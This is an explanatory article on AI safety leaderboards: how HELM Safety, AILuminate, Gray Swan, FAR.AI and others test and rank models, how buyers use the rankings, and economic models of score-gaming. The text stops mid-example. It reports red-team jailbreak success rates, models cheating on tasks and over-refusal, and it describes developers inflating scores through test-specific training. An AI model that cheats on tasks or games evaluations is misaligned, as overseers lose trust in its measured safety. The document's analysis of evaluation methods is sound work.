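# How safety leaderboards shape what AI developers train for and which models buyers choose

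## What is a safety leaderboard, and how does it turn tests into a ranking?

A safety leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models, or of the companies that develop them, by results on safety tests or by safety practices. Most of the ranked models are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as "agents" that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Universities, nonprofits, software vendors and testing firms publish these rankings, and they disagree on what to test and how to add up the results.

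Safety leaderboards are new. By late 2024, safety testing still lacked the kind of fairly standard set of tests used by capability leaderboards, which rank models by skill or user preference. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey, which found that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018 but that only 12 had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024.

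Since then publishers have begun to pitch safety rankings to buyers. Microsoft added one to its model catalog in June 2025. MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association that runs AI benchmarks, says one purpose of its own is to inform purchasers. Once a ranking affects sales, a developer has a commercial reason to raise its score, and some ways of raising a score don't make the model safer. There is little direct evidence that this has happened with safety rankings, and much of the argument relies on evidence from capability leaderboards and safety ratings for other products. How much a developer can raise its score without making the model safer depends on how the evaluator turns the model's answers into a rank.

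### From answers to a score

Most safety leaderboards start from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Most of the items are requests that a model should refuse. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the benchmarks in HELM Safety, consists of 100 plainly unsafe prompts, such as a question about how to make a bomb. The evaluator sends each item to the model and marks the reply as harmful or harmless. Large tests produce thousands of replies, so another language model usually marks them, and it makes mistakes too. Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on one batch of especially harmful replies and got a usable verdict on only 73% of them, largely because the model declined to grade such material. They chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges instead.

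The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that get the model to do what it should refuse, so lower is better. The rate depends heavily on how the evaluator counts. Arena, a company that grew out of a Berkeley research project and also ranks models by users' blind votes, published its first safety leaderboard for agents on December 3, 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from real users' conversations and sent each one five times to 15 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download and run. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they carried out 28.8% of the requests at least once in five tries. For the most compliant model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, the two figures were 44.2% and 68.3%. The higher figure matters more to an attacker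 who can repeat a request.

A model could reduce its attack success rate to zero by refusing everything. Many evaluators therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The best-known kind of test item comes from XSTest, which, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe prompts that resemble them. For example, an overcautious model might refuse to tell a programmer how to "kill" a Docker process, which only means stopping a piece of software.

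Evaluators also have to decide who may see the questions. Publishing them lets anyone check and rerun the test, but the questions, or close copies of them, can then end up in the training data for later models, a problem researchers call contamination. Some evaluators therefore use private items, which are test questions they keep from developers and the public.

### A single public benchmark

Azure AI Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building software on models from many developers. Its safety leaderboard had a very simple design at launch. Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, announced that customers could now weigh safety alongside quality, cost and throughput on the platform. The ranking used HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests in seven categories, from cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons to harassment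 and copyright violations. Microsoft measured each model's attack success rate on three groups of these requests (standard, contextual and copyright), combined the results and ranked the model with the lowest rate first.

Customers also got a chart that plotted safety against quality, which they could use to find the safest model at a given level of quality or the highest-quality model that met their own safety threshold. There were separate lists for each of the three groups, for detecting toxic text, and for knowledge of dangerous subjects. The last list needs careful reading, because a higher score means the model knows more about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons.

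A buyer can grasp this design in a minute, but its single number lumps copyright infringement together with help on weapons. Attack success rate also doesn't measure over-refusal, though the quality chart might expose a model that refuses a great deal. Liu acknowledges that no single open-source benchmark can represent the whole of model safety, and that most suffer from saturation, where the top models score so well that the test no longer separates them, or from a poor fit between the test and the risk it is meant to measure. Scores can therefore overstate or understate how safely a model behaves in use. Liu describes HarmBench as giving a high-level view of safety trends, although the same post introduces the leaderboard as highlighting the safest models.

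Tests with the same benchmark name can differ. HELM Safety also includes HarmBench, but according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM puts each harmful request to the model directly and grades the reply with its own classifier, whereas the original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack and uses a different judge. The lab marks the HELM version, which has results for 81 models, as saturated. When Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on the plain prompts and then on an adversarial version, scores fell by 25.9% on average and the order changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed first, but GPT-4 Turbo dropped from third to sixth and GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second. A buyer worried about deliberate attacks should therefore have preferred GPT-4o mini to GPT-4 Turbo, even though the plain prompts ranked GPT-4 Turbo higher.

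### Several tests in one score

A leaderboard can make up for the narrowness of one test by combining several. In November 2024, HELM Safety ranked 24 models on five benchmarks. One tested for social bias, and the other four were SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, XSTest and a collection of conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model. Kaiyom and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the plain mean. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first. They cautioned that they could not certify any model as safe, and that the high scores at the top were already a possible sign of saturation. According to *AI Safety Newsletter #66* from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, the center's Risk Index similarly averages six tests of high-risk behavior on a scale from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning safer models.

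A plain mean gives every benchmark the same weight, which is no more neutral than any other weighting. In HELM Safety, a multiple-choice test of social bias counts as much as HarmBench, and the only benchmark that measures over-refusal can contribute at most a fifth of the total.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a composite index built around the trade-off. The company, which compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026, to help users and decision-makers choose between them. It adapted four of the index's five evaluations from public ones (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction.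 It leaves out bias, manipulation and political slant, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and privacy, where it depends on context.

For each model the company measures the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. It then combines the two in a refusal-weighted mean, an average in which refusals count for more. How much more can decide who wins. Take two imaginary models and two sets of weights, chosen only for illustration:

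| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 92% |
| Harmless requests answered | 70% | 95% |
| Score with refusals weighted 2 to 1 | 88.7 | 93.0 |
| Score with refusals weighted 9 to 1 | 95.2 | 92.3 |

At a weighting of 2 to 1, model A scores (2 × 98 + 70) / 3, or 88.7, and loses clearly. At 9 to 1, it scores (9 × 98 + 70) / 10, or 95.2, and wins. Model A takes the lead at about 4.2 to 1, although neither model has changed. A firm building a homework helper for children might well want the heavier weight on refusals, and a security team whose staff often ask about malware probably would not, but both will see the same published ranking.

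Real models score closely enough for the choice of weights to change their ranking. The FORTRESS benchmark pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart. In *FORTRESS* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average risk score of 14.09 out of 100 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, while OpenAI's o1 had 21.69 and 5.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much higher risk score, 66.29, and an over-refusal score of 1.4. Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard ranks models by risk alone and shows over-refusal in parentheses, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet places above o1. Subtracting each score from 100 and combining the results as in the table can reverse that order. OpenAI's o1 leads by 83.8 to 83.3 when risk has twice the weight of over-refusal, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads by 85.1 to 80.0 when risk has nine times the weight. The reversal matches the one in the table, though the totals are rough because a risk score is not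 the same thing as a refusal rate.

Artificial Analysis also tests proprietary and open-weight models under different conditions, which affects its ranking. Models on sale usually come with safeguards, which include refusal training and the filters and monitors that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever safeguards those services apply, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without any safety classifiers. Its reasoning is that a determined wrongdoer would encounter the models in this state, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filters off. This is a fair way to judge misuse by strangers, but it is less fair to an open-weight model that a buyer, such as a bank, intends to run behind its own filters.

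### Hidden questions and live attackers

MLCommons designed its AILuminate benchmark assuming that some developers might try to beat the test without improving their products. The benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, of which MLCommons publishes 12,000 for practice and keeps 12,000 private for the official test. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that a group of language models judges the answers, and that MLCommons does not reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts. A developer who knew could filter its model's answers through the same judges, and the resulting system would get a perfect score "despite being less than perfectly safe". The rules discourage any technique that raises the score without a matching gain in safety, and a violation can lead to a permanent ban.

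The result is a single grade, from Poor to Excellent, which Ghosh and colleagues intend for nontechnical people with a yes-or-no question such as "Should I buy this system?" The arithmetic behind it is short. MLCommons takes the percentage of a system's answers that break the benchmark's rules and divides it by the same percentage for a reference:

ratio = system's violation rate / reference violation rate

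The reference is the worse score of the two best-scoring open-weight systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio of 0.5 or below earns a Very Good, above 0.5 and up to 1.5 a Good, above 1.5 but below 3 a Fair, and 3 or more a Poor. Only Excellent has a fixed threshold, a violation rate of no more than 0.1%.

Four of the five grades are therefore relative, so a model's grade can change even if the model doesn't. If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its answers and a system on sale does so in 1%, the system gets a Very Good. If better small models come out and the reference rate drops to 1%, the same system gets only a Good. Ghosh and colleagues want this to happen because it raises expectations over time, but a buyer whose contract requires "Very Good or better" could find that an unchanged system no longer qualifies.

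MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems under version 1.0. None was graded Excellent, four were Very Good (two Claude 3.5 models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE), eight were Good, two Fair and one Poor. Both Fair grades went to models from the French company Mistral, and versions of the same models with a filter on their output scored one grade higher, at Good. This suggests that Artificial Analysis's decision to test open-weight models without a filter could also shift their places on its list.

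The grades are also less exact than they look. Ghosh and colleagues report that the automatic judges tend to mark safe answers as unsafe, and that the margin of error on a result can span more than one grade. Using the same judges on the reference cancels part of the bias toward unsafe marks. The test uses only single-message prompts and leaves out expert attackers, who the researchers warn would get harmful answers far more often.

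Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests models against expert attackers. Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data, and adds attacks from public contests in which people try to break models whose names they cannot see. It has held 19 contests since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million in prizes. In the contest that ended on November 27, 2026, which included 24 models, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

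By early December 2026 the tracker held 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Each report gives a separate figure for every benchmark the model was tested on. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards is 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological ones, and the model cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks. The corresponding figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon are 5.7%, 6.2% and 8.0%. This format leaves the weighting to readers, who can decide, for example, that cheating matters more than chemical weapons. Outsiders cannot inspect private test questions, so they have to trust Gray Swan that the questions are good.

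*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the Berkeley nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks four models in dollars rather than percentages. The ranking is based on what it would cost an attacker to find a reliable way past each model's safeguards on chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A method counted only if the same method worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding one cost $58 across all the fields and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it also cost less than $300. The testers found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

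That last figure is a lower bound on the cost of a search that broke neither model, so it gives little basis for ranking the two against each other. FAR.AI adds that the dollar amounts assume a low-effort attacker using its own toolkit. An expert would find more ways to break the models, ten times as many for some. Still, the gap between the two pairs of models is too wide to be explained by any plausible flaw in the method. Most of the systems are rated Good or Very Good on AILuminate's scale, but a test that keeps attacking until a model fails can separate models that score alike on a fixed list of questions.

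### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) on questions like whether they would delay a dangerous release and whether an employee who raised the alarm would keep their job. Model scores don't show this because they describe only how a model behaved on a test. The summer 2026 edition covers nine developers, using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

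Staff at the institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then read the files and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. The grades run from A+, worth 4.3 points, to F, worth 0, and the experts judged each company against an absolute standard rather than against its rivals. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall result. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F.

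Test results play a small part in this. Four of the nine indicators under current harms are benchmarks or sets of benchmarks, including HELM Safety. If an expert gave all nine equal weight, those four would determine about 7% of a company's overall grade. For example, the reviewers found Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results stronger than expected and gave it a C- for current harms, level with Z.ai and ahead of Meta. But it got Fs for risk assessment and existential safety, and its overall grade was a D-.

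The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves and often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Some indicators also reward companies for answering the institute's survey or for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A reader who rejects that ban will want to take this into account when reading the grades. Each grade covers a whole company, so it does not help in choosing between two models from the same developer.

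## Do buyers choose models by their safety rankings?

No study appears to have measured whether a higher safety rank increases a model's sales. The indirect evidence consists of surveys and interviews about how people choose models, and records of which models customers use. Nearly all of it concerns capability leaderboards. Companies seem to use those early on to shortlist models, then choose based on their own tests, price, security and existing suppliers. Buyers may well use safety rankings the same way, but this is an inference.

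### Three uses of a ranking

Buyers can use a safety ranking as a first filter and consider only the models near the top. They can also set a minimum score, above which extra points make no difference. Or they can weigh the score against price and quality in the final choice. Minimum scores and weights are procurement criteria, the terms on which a buyer chooses a supplier. Filtering is often less formal, since a manager may just glance at a leaderboard before calling a few vendors.

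The same scores can produce a different winner each way, as with these three invented models:

| | Safety score | Score for price and quality | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 70 | 82.5 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Model C | 72 | 88 | 80 |

Knowing that buyers look at a safety ranking isn't enough to tell how much a place on it is worth, because buyers can use the same ranking to choose different models. A buyer who shortlists the two safest models and then compares price and quality buys model B. A buyer who accepts any model with a safety score of at least 70 buys model C, and one who makes safety half of a model's total score buys model A.

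### What companies report

The most direct evidence on how buyers filter models comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In spring 2025 it surveyed 100 chief information officers, the executives who run a company's technology, in 15 industries and spoke with more than two dozen corporate buyers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* that companies increasingly used outside benchmarks such as LM Arena (now called Arena) as an initial filter. They compare this to how companies use the research firm Gartner's charts to sort software suppliers. The buyers called such benchmarks just one factor, and one said it was hard to pick a model without trying it and hearing from employees.

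The Arena ranking that these buyers had in mind is based on users' votes and has little to do with safety. Security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability as reasons for choosing a model, which is a more promising result for safety rankings. But "security" can mean several things to a company. Wang and colleagues discuss data security as a reason large firms like to run open models on their own machines. A model that refuses every request for bomb-making instructions could still run on a service that leaks a customer's files, and a ranking by attack success rate wouldn't reveal the leak.

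Cost also mattered more because buyers saw less difference between models. One executive told the firm that all the models now did well enough on most tasks. Companies often chose models for simple internal jobs on cost alone, but tended to prefer leading models from well-known brands for customer-facing applications.

Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in both the models and the leaderboard. A follow-up survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), discloses that the firm is an investor in OpenAI. The firm also co-led the first funding round of the company behind Arena, which raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025). That news came out on May 21, 2025, less than two weeks after the earlier survey closed and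 about three weeks before Andreessen Horowitz published its results. The firm invested again in January 2026, in a $150 million round that valued the company at $1.7 billion, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026).

The 2025 article mentions neither stake. An investor in Arena benefits if executives believe their peers consult it, so the claim that its use is growing deserves some caution. The claim that buyers insist on doing their own tests is easier to believe, since it doesn't help Arena's business.

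The follow-up survey covered 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. An outside vendor picked them from its own database rather than at random. The survey has no results on safety rankings, but it shows that other factors can decide a purchase before anyone opens a leaderboard. 65% of the companies preferred to buy from established software suppliers where they could, citing trust, easy integration with their existing systems and simpler purchasing. A company that already pays for Microsoft's office software may end up with whichever model Microsoft has built into it.

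In the 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues asked executives about software development and data analysis, the areas where Anthropic led. The executives consistently credited rapid gains in what the models could do. VentureBeat, a technology news site, has described safety as the feature that won Anthropic its corporate customers, and the timing fits. An Anthropic model topped HELM Safety in November 2024, and by January 2026 Anthropic had made the largest gain of any leading developer since the previous May, with 44% of the surveyed companies using its models in production. A reputation for safety may also have helped, but sales growth alone can't separate its effect from that of more capable models.

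There doesn't seem to be a newer survey on rankings from a body without a commercial interest in AI. Futurum Group, a technology research firm, asked 876 decision-makers how they select AI vendors. The most common criterion was expertise and experience with AI, at 52%, followed by data handling and privacy controls at 51% and price at 45%. These criteria mostly concern the company rather than the model, and a buyer would learn little about any of them from a benchmark of harmful requests.

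One survey result gives a reason to expect that rankings matter. According to Fortune (2026), a third of respondents in a survey of corporate AI buyers said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. They complained of too many options with similar marketing, and 69% of the tools they named came up only once. Buyers who have no time to test tools have to rely on someone else's judgment, and public rankings are free to read. However, the survey covered AI tools in general, and a Microsoft vice president wrote its foreword.

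### What people say in interviews

Interviews show in more detail how scores affect decisions, but their samples are very small. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked on products (among them a nurse and a venture capitalist), eight in research and three in policy. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and participants' referrals, and nearly all the participants were men.

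Their best-known finding is that a bad score is more likely to rule a model out than a good score is to get it accepted. If buyers behaved this way, a safety leaderboard would hurt the models at the bottom more than it helped those at the top. But most of the examples concern teams testing their own models, and stopping work on your own model is a different decision from rejecting a supplier's. One participant described engineers working late to fix a model whose scores had dropped before its release, and another said a very poor result could be a "hammer blow" that ended a project.

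The participants didn't all agree. A software developer said that people made small code changes because of benchmarks, but that he had never seen anyone base a product launch decision on one. The product and policy workers generally wanted more evidence before making a consequential decision, and several built their own tests.

They were especially doubtful about public benchmarks when safety was at stake. One participant, who developed safety tests for a company, said public ones didn't fit because the company had its own policy on what a model may do. A policy researcher said that comparing two models was feasible, but that judging a model's absolute risk was much harder because people use models in ways that a test doesn't cover. If that is right, safety scores are better for narrowing down a list of models than for deciding whether a model is safe enough for the job. The scores can put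 models in roughly the right order even if a score of, say, 80 doesn't mean that a model is safe enough.

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) asked eight computer science researchers how they choose language models. The participants were six graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and by referral. None was buying for a company. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and one said 90% of model use came from recommendations. The participants trusted their peers more than independent evaluators, and independent evaluators more than the companies selling the models.

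The title refers to the claim that all eight researchers distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. By the paper's own counts, however, five of the eight had known little or nothing about such leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using them to narrow down the options. The interviewer also showed participants examples of leaderboards, so some may have formed their opinions during the interview. It is safer to conclude that a few of these researchers used rankings to filter models and most chose a model without using rankings.

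Rankings could still have influenced buyers indirectly, since a colleague who recommends a model may have got the idea from a leaderboard. Interviews with the buyers wouldn't reveal this.

All eight participants preferred rankings based on people's votes to rankings based on fixed tests, partly because they found the votes easier to interpret. Most safety leaderboards use fixed tests. When Sadeghi and colleagues asked what was missing from leaderboards, seven of the eight wanted to see cost, while only the researchers in systems and privacy asked for tests of how well a model withstands attack.

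### What customers actually use

People don't always choose as they say they do, so usage records are a useful check. The best public ones come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's figures with data on companies that use models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The paper measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that models process and sellers charge for, and links models to their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages several capability benchmarks.

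Most use does not go to the models at the top of the index. In December 2025, the best available model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter went through models scoring roughly 0.6 or less. The models people used for programming averaged 0.51, and those they used for translation averaged 0.32. No single model led in every kind of work. For many jobs, customers seem to want a model that is good enough and then consider other factors.

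Index scores also don't account for some large differences in demand. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same score, yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss real differences in quality, or that customers may value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy concerns or less customer support.

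An early case study, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), found that in April 2025 developers on OpenRouter used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost more ($3 per million input tokens, against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4%, against 72.9%). This may be partly because Gemini was new and at first available only in a free version with capped use. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may have had strengths that the benchmark didn't measure, a stronger brand or a better fit with popular coding tools.

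Price also does little to predict which model customers choose. *State of AI* (2026), an industry report, found that across different models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price goes with only about 0.5–0.7% more use. Those models differ greatly in quality, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if one developer cut its prices. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open model and found that a 10% lower price goes with about 11% more use, partly because OpenRouter's software can send requests to a cheap host automatically. The two results are compatible because customers may shop around for a good price once they have chosen a model.

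Something other than price and capability scores therefore affects demand. A reputation for safety could be part of it, but the data don't show that it is, because neither OpenRouter's records nor Azure's contain safety scores. Demirer and colleagues also didn't test whether a model's rank on any leaderboard affects demand. They call OpenRouter's own ranking of models by use influential, but they didn't measure its influence.

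Many customers stay with a model or its successors, whatever first drew them to it. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous Sonnet model fell by almost as much as use of the new one rose, while rival models lost little. On Azure, more than half of the firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others put over 90% of their use through one. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data through April 2026, found that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month. Large companies do work with more models (81% of those in Andreessen Horowitz's 2026 survey had three or more model families in testing or production), but that count includes models they were only trying out.

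Switching models takes work, so a ranking would matter most when a company first picks a model or has some reason to reconsider. At other times, a rival could climb several places without winning many customers. One executive in the 2025 survey said the company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models and that checking a replacement would take a lot of engineering time.

These data also have limits. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, including many startups, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. A hospital or a bank may care much more about safety. Two of the four researchers behind the main study work at Microsoft and one at Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models.

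Caoui (2025) estimated consumer demand for AI models from votes in which people compared two models' answers, and found that people tended to prefer models with better benchmark results. This shows that benchmarks capture some of what people value. The study can't show whether a published rank changes what people buy, because the voters were judging answers rather than buying models.

To isolate the effect of a safety rank, a researcher would need cases in which the rank changed but the model didn't. For example, an unchanged model's MLCommons grade can fall when better small models come out, and a publisher can reorder its list by changing its scoring weights. If customers switched models after such a change, the ranking would be the likely cause. Microsoft could run a cleaner test by showing the safety leaderboard in its model catalog to some customers and hiding it from others. The Azure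 data that Demirer and colleagues used end in June 2025, the month Microsoft launched that leaderboard, which is too early to show any effect.

### Scores as a cut-off

Some publishers have suggested that companies make a safety score a formal requirement. The clearest case is RiskRubric, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, launched in September 2025 with Harmonic, Haize Labs and Noma. It is meant to help buyers, builders and regulators compare the risks of AI models (Cloud Security Alliance, *RiskRubric Overview*, 2025). It rates each model on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. At launch, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) promoted the ratings as a way to approve models without guesswork.

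Hugging Face's post about the results, *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai*, recommends that teams set a minimum score, such as 75, for buying or deploying a model. That cut-off would exclude models scoring between 50 and 67, which the post describes as offering only medium to low protection. The post also reports that most models were either well protected or in that middle band, with fewer in between. If 75 falls in that gap, small scoring errors would change the outcome for only a few models.

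A combined score can hide a weakness that a particular buyer cares about. If the six ratings counted equally, for example, a model with 82 on five of them and 40 on safety would average 75 and pass. According to the post, safety ratings tend to rise and fall with security ratings, so scores this uneven may be rare. A buyer worried about harmful answers could avoid the problem by setting a separate minimum for safety.

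Some evidence suggests that companies use cut-offs like this, but it comes from someone with an interest in the product. In a comment under the post, a co-author wrote that several companies automatically fast-track models that score above a set threshold. For models below it, the companies require further review, add controls or limit what staff may use them for. The co-author named no companies and gave no figures. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) has since written that the grades proved useful in procurement, also without giving figures.

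If the comment is accurate, these companies use the score less strictly than the post recommends. A model that misses the cut-off can still be approved, but approval takes longer and may come with restrictions. The developer could lose some sales, particularly where a rival's model is available the same day, but this is a much smaller penalty than exclusion. The comment also describes decisions about deployment, which a company may make well after it has paid for a model.

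### Government purchasing

Governments could give a safety ranking much more force than a private company can, because one purchasing rule can bind many agencies. They also have a long history with benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues trace benchmarks back to computer hardware tests meant to help buyers choose among a growing range of machines. Public agencies particularly needed standard tests because they had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly, while private firms could settle for cheaper, less rigorous methods.

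In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, launched USAi, a free platform where federal agencies can try out AI models. GSA presented it as a way to explore models before deciding what to buy. FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) reported that a month later the platform offered models from OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Each model goes through three evaluations before agencies can test it: a safety evaluation, which includes checking whether it produces hate speech; an evaluation of how well it answers questions; and red-teaming, in which testers try to make it fail.

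Agencies can compare models directly, and GSA tells them which have the highest and lowest bias scores, so buyers see something close to a ranking when they choose. But GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, told FedScoop that each agency has to decide for itself what risk is acceptable. An agency may therefore choose the model with the worst bias score if it has other reasons to want it.

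GSA gives every agency its own copy of the platform and can't see the usage data other agencies collect. This protects their privacy but leaves no central record of whether the scores changed anyone's choice. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, didn't expect agencies to use the platform long term and thought the market could eventually take over.

On March 18, 2026, GSA signed an agreement to get help with the testing from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures the abilities and security of leading models. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop ways to evaluate performance, security and functionality in agencies' actual work. The plans include guidelines for assessing models before deployment and tools for measuring their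 performance afterwards. The announcement doesn't mention a minimum safety score or any leaderboard ranking.

A rule that requires testing has a different effect from one that requires a rank. If an agency must test a model before buying it, a model ranked tenth can still win the contract, as long as it does the agency's work well and the agency accepts the risks. Suppliers then have a reason to cooperate with evaluators and do well on the agency's own tasks. If a contract is open only to the top five models on a named leaderboard, the supplier in sixth place loses the sale however small the gap, and the leaderboard's publisher in effect decides who may bid. A minimum score is a little less restrictive because any number of suppliers can meet it, but the sale still depends on one publisher's test. USAi and the agreement with CAISI give agencies better ways to test models, and neither makes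 a sale depend on a public safety ranking.

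## Why would a published ranking change what a developer works on?

A buyer can compare prices and try out a model's writing or code, but can't easily check whether the model would help a stranger plan an attack. Months of use without an incident may only mean that nobody has tried to misuse it. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI and treats benchmark scores as stand-ins for what buyers can't assess themselves.

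A higher safety score is worth money to a developer if even some buyers use it to filter models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a benchmark score as the sum of the model's true quality, a systematic error and random noise. Developers can raise the score through real safety work, such as training the model to resist new kinds of attack. They can also increase the error in their favor through score-specific work, such as drilling the model on published test questions. Buyers see only the total, so those who rely on it pay the same for either kind of improvement in the score.

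Economic theory predicts how a developer would split its effort between the two, but these predictions depend on assumptions and don't show what any developer has done.

### Rewarding the measurable part

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who pays someone to do several things but can measure only some of them. Pay then affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention among tasks. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. In an extreme case of score-specific work that Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention, a South Carolina teacher gave her students answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

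"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) proves that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no reward for results. This holds when tasks compete for the same attention, the unmeasured part is essential, and people will do some work without a bonus. It may explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, since a builder rushing to earn it would take less care. By the same logic, having no safety ranking could be better than having one if developers would do some safety work anyway. But while an employer can choose not to pay by results, nobody can stop buyers from acting on a score once it is public.

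Goodhart's law, the better-known version of this worry, holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026, *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*). Unlike the multitask theory, which is about the work behind the score, the law is about the score itself, which can become less accurate even as the thing it measures improves.

### A worked example

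In an invented example, a developer does x units of real safety work and y units of score-specific work. Its true safety is x and its score is x + 2y, so a unit of score-specific work raises the score twice as much as a unit of real safety work.

With a fixed budget of 10 units and no ranking, the developer spends everything on real safety and has a score of 10. Once there is a ranking, the developer wants the highest score it can get. Moving a unit from real safety (x) to work that raises only the score (y) loses one point and gains two, so the developer moves all 10. Its score doubles to 20 and its true safety falls to 0.

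Now suppose the developer can expand its effort instead. Its total cost is (x² + y²)/2, which means that each extra unit of either kind of work costs more than the last, and every point of score earns it b. It chooses x and y to maximize

profit = b(x + 2y) − (x² + y²)/2

One more unit of real work earns the developer b and costs x, so it stops at x = b. It stops score-specific work at y = 2b, where the cost of another unit, y, equals the 2b that unit earns. Without a ranking, b is zero and the developer does neither kind of work. The ranking therefore raises true safety from 0 to b, although the score, 5b, overstates it by a factor of five.

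Private items make score-specific work less effective because the developer can't practice on the real questions. Suppose they cut its return from 2 points per unit to 0.5:

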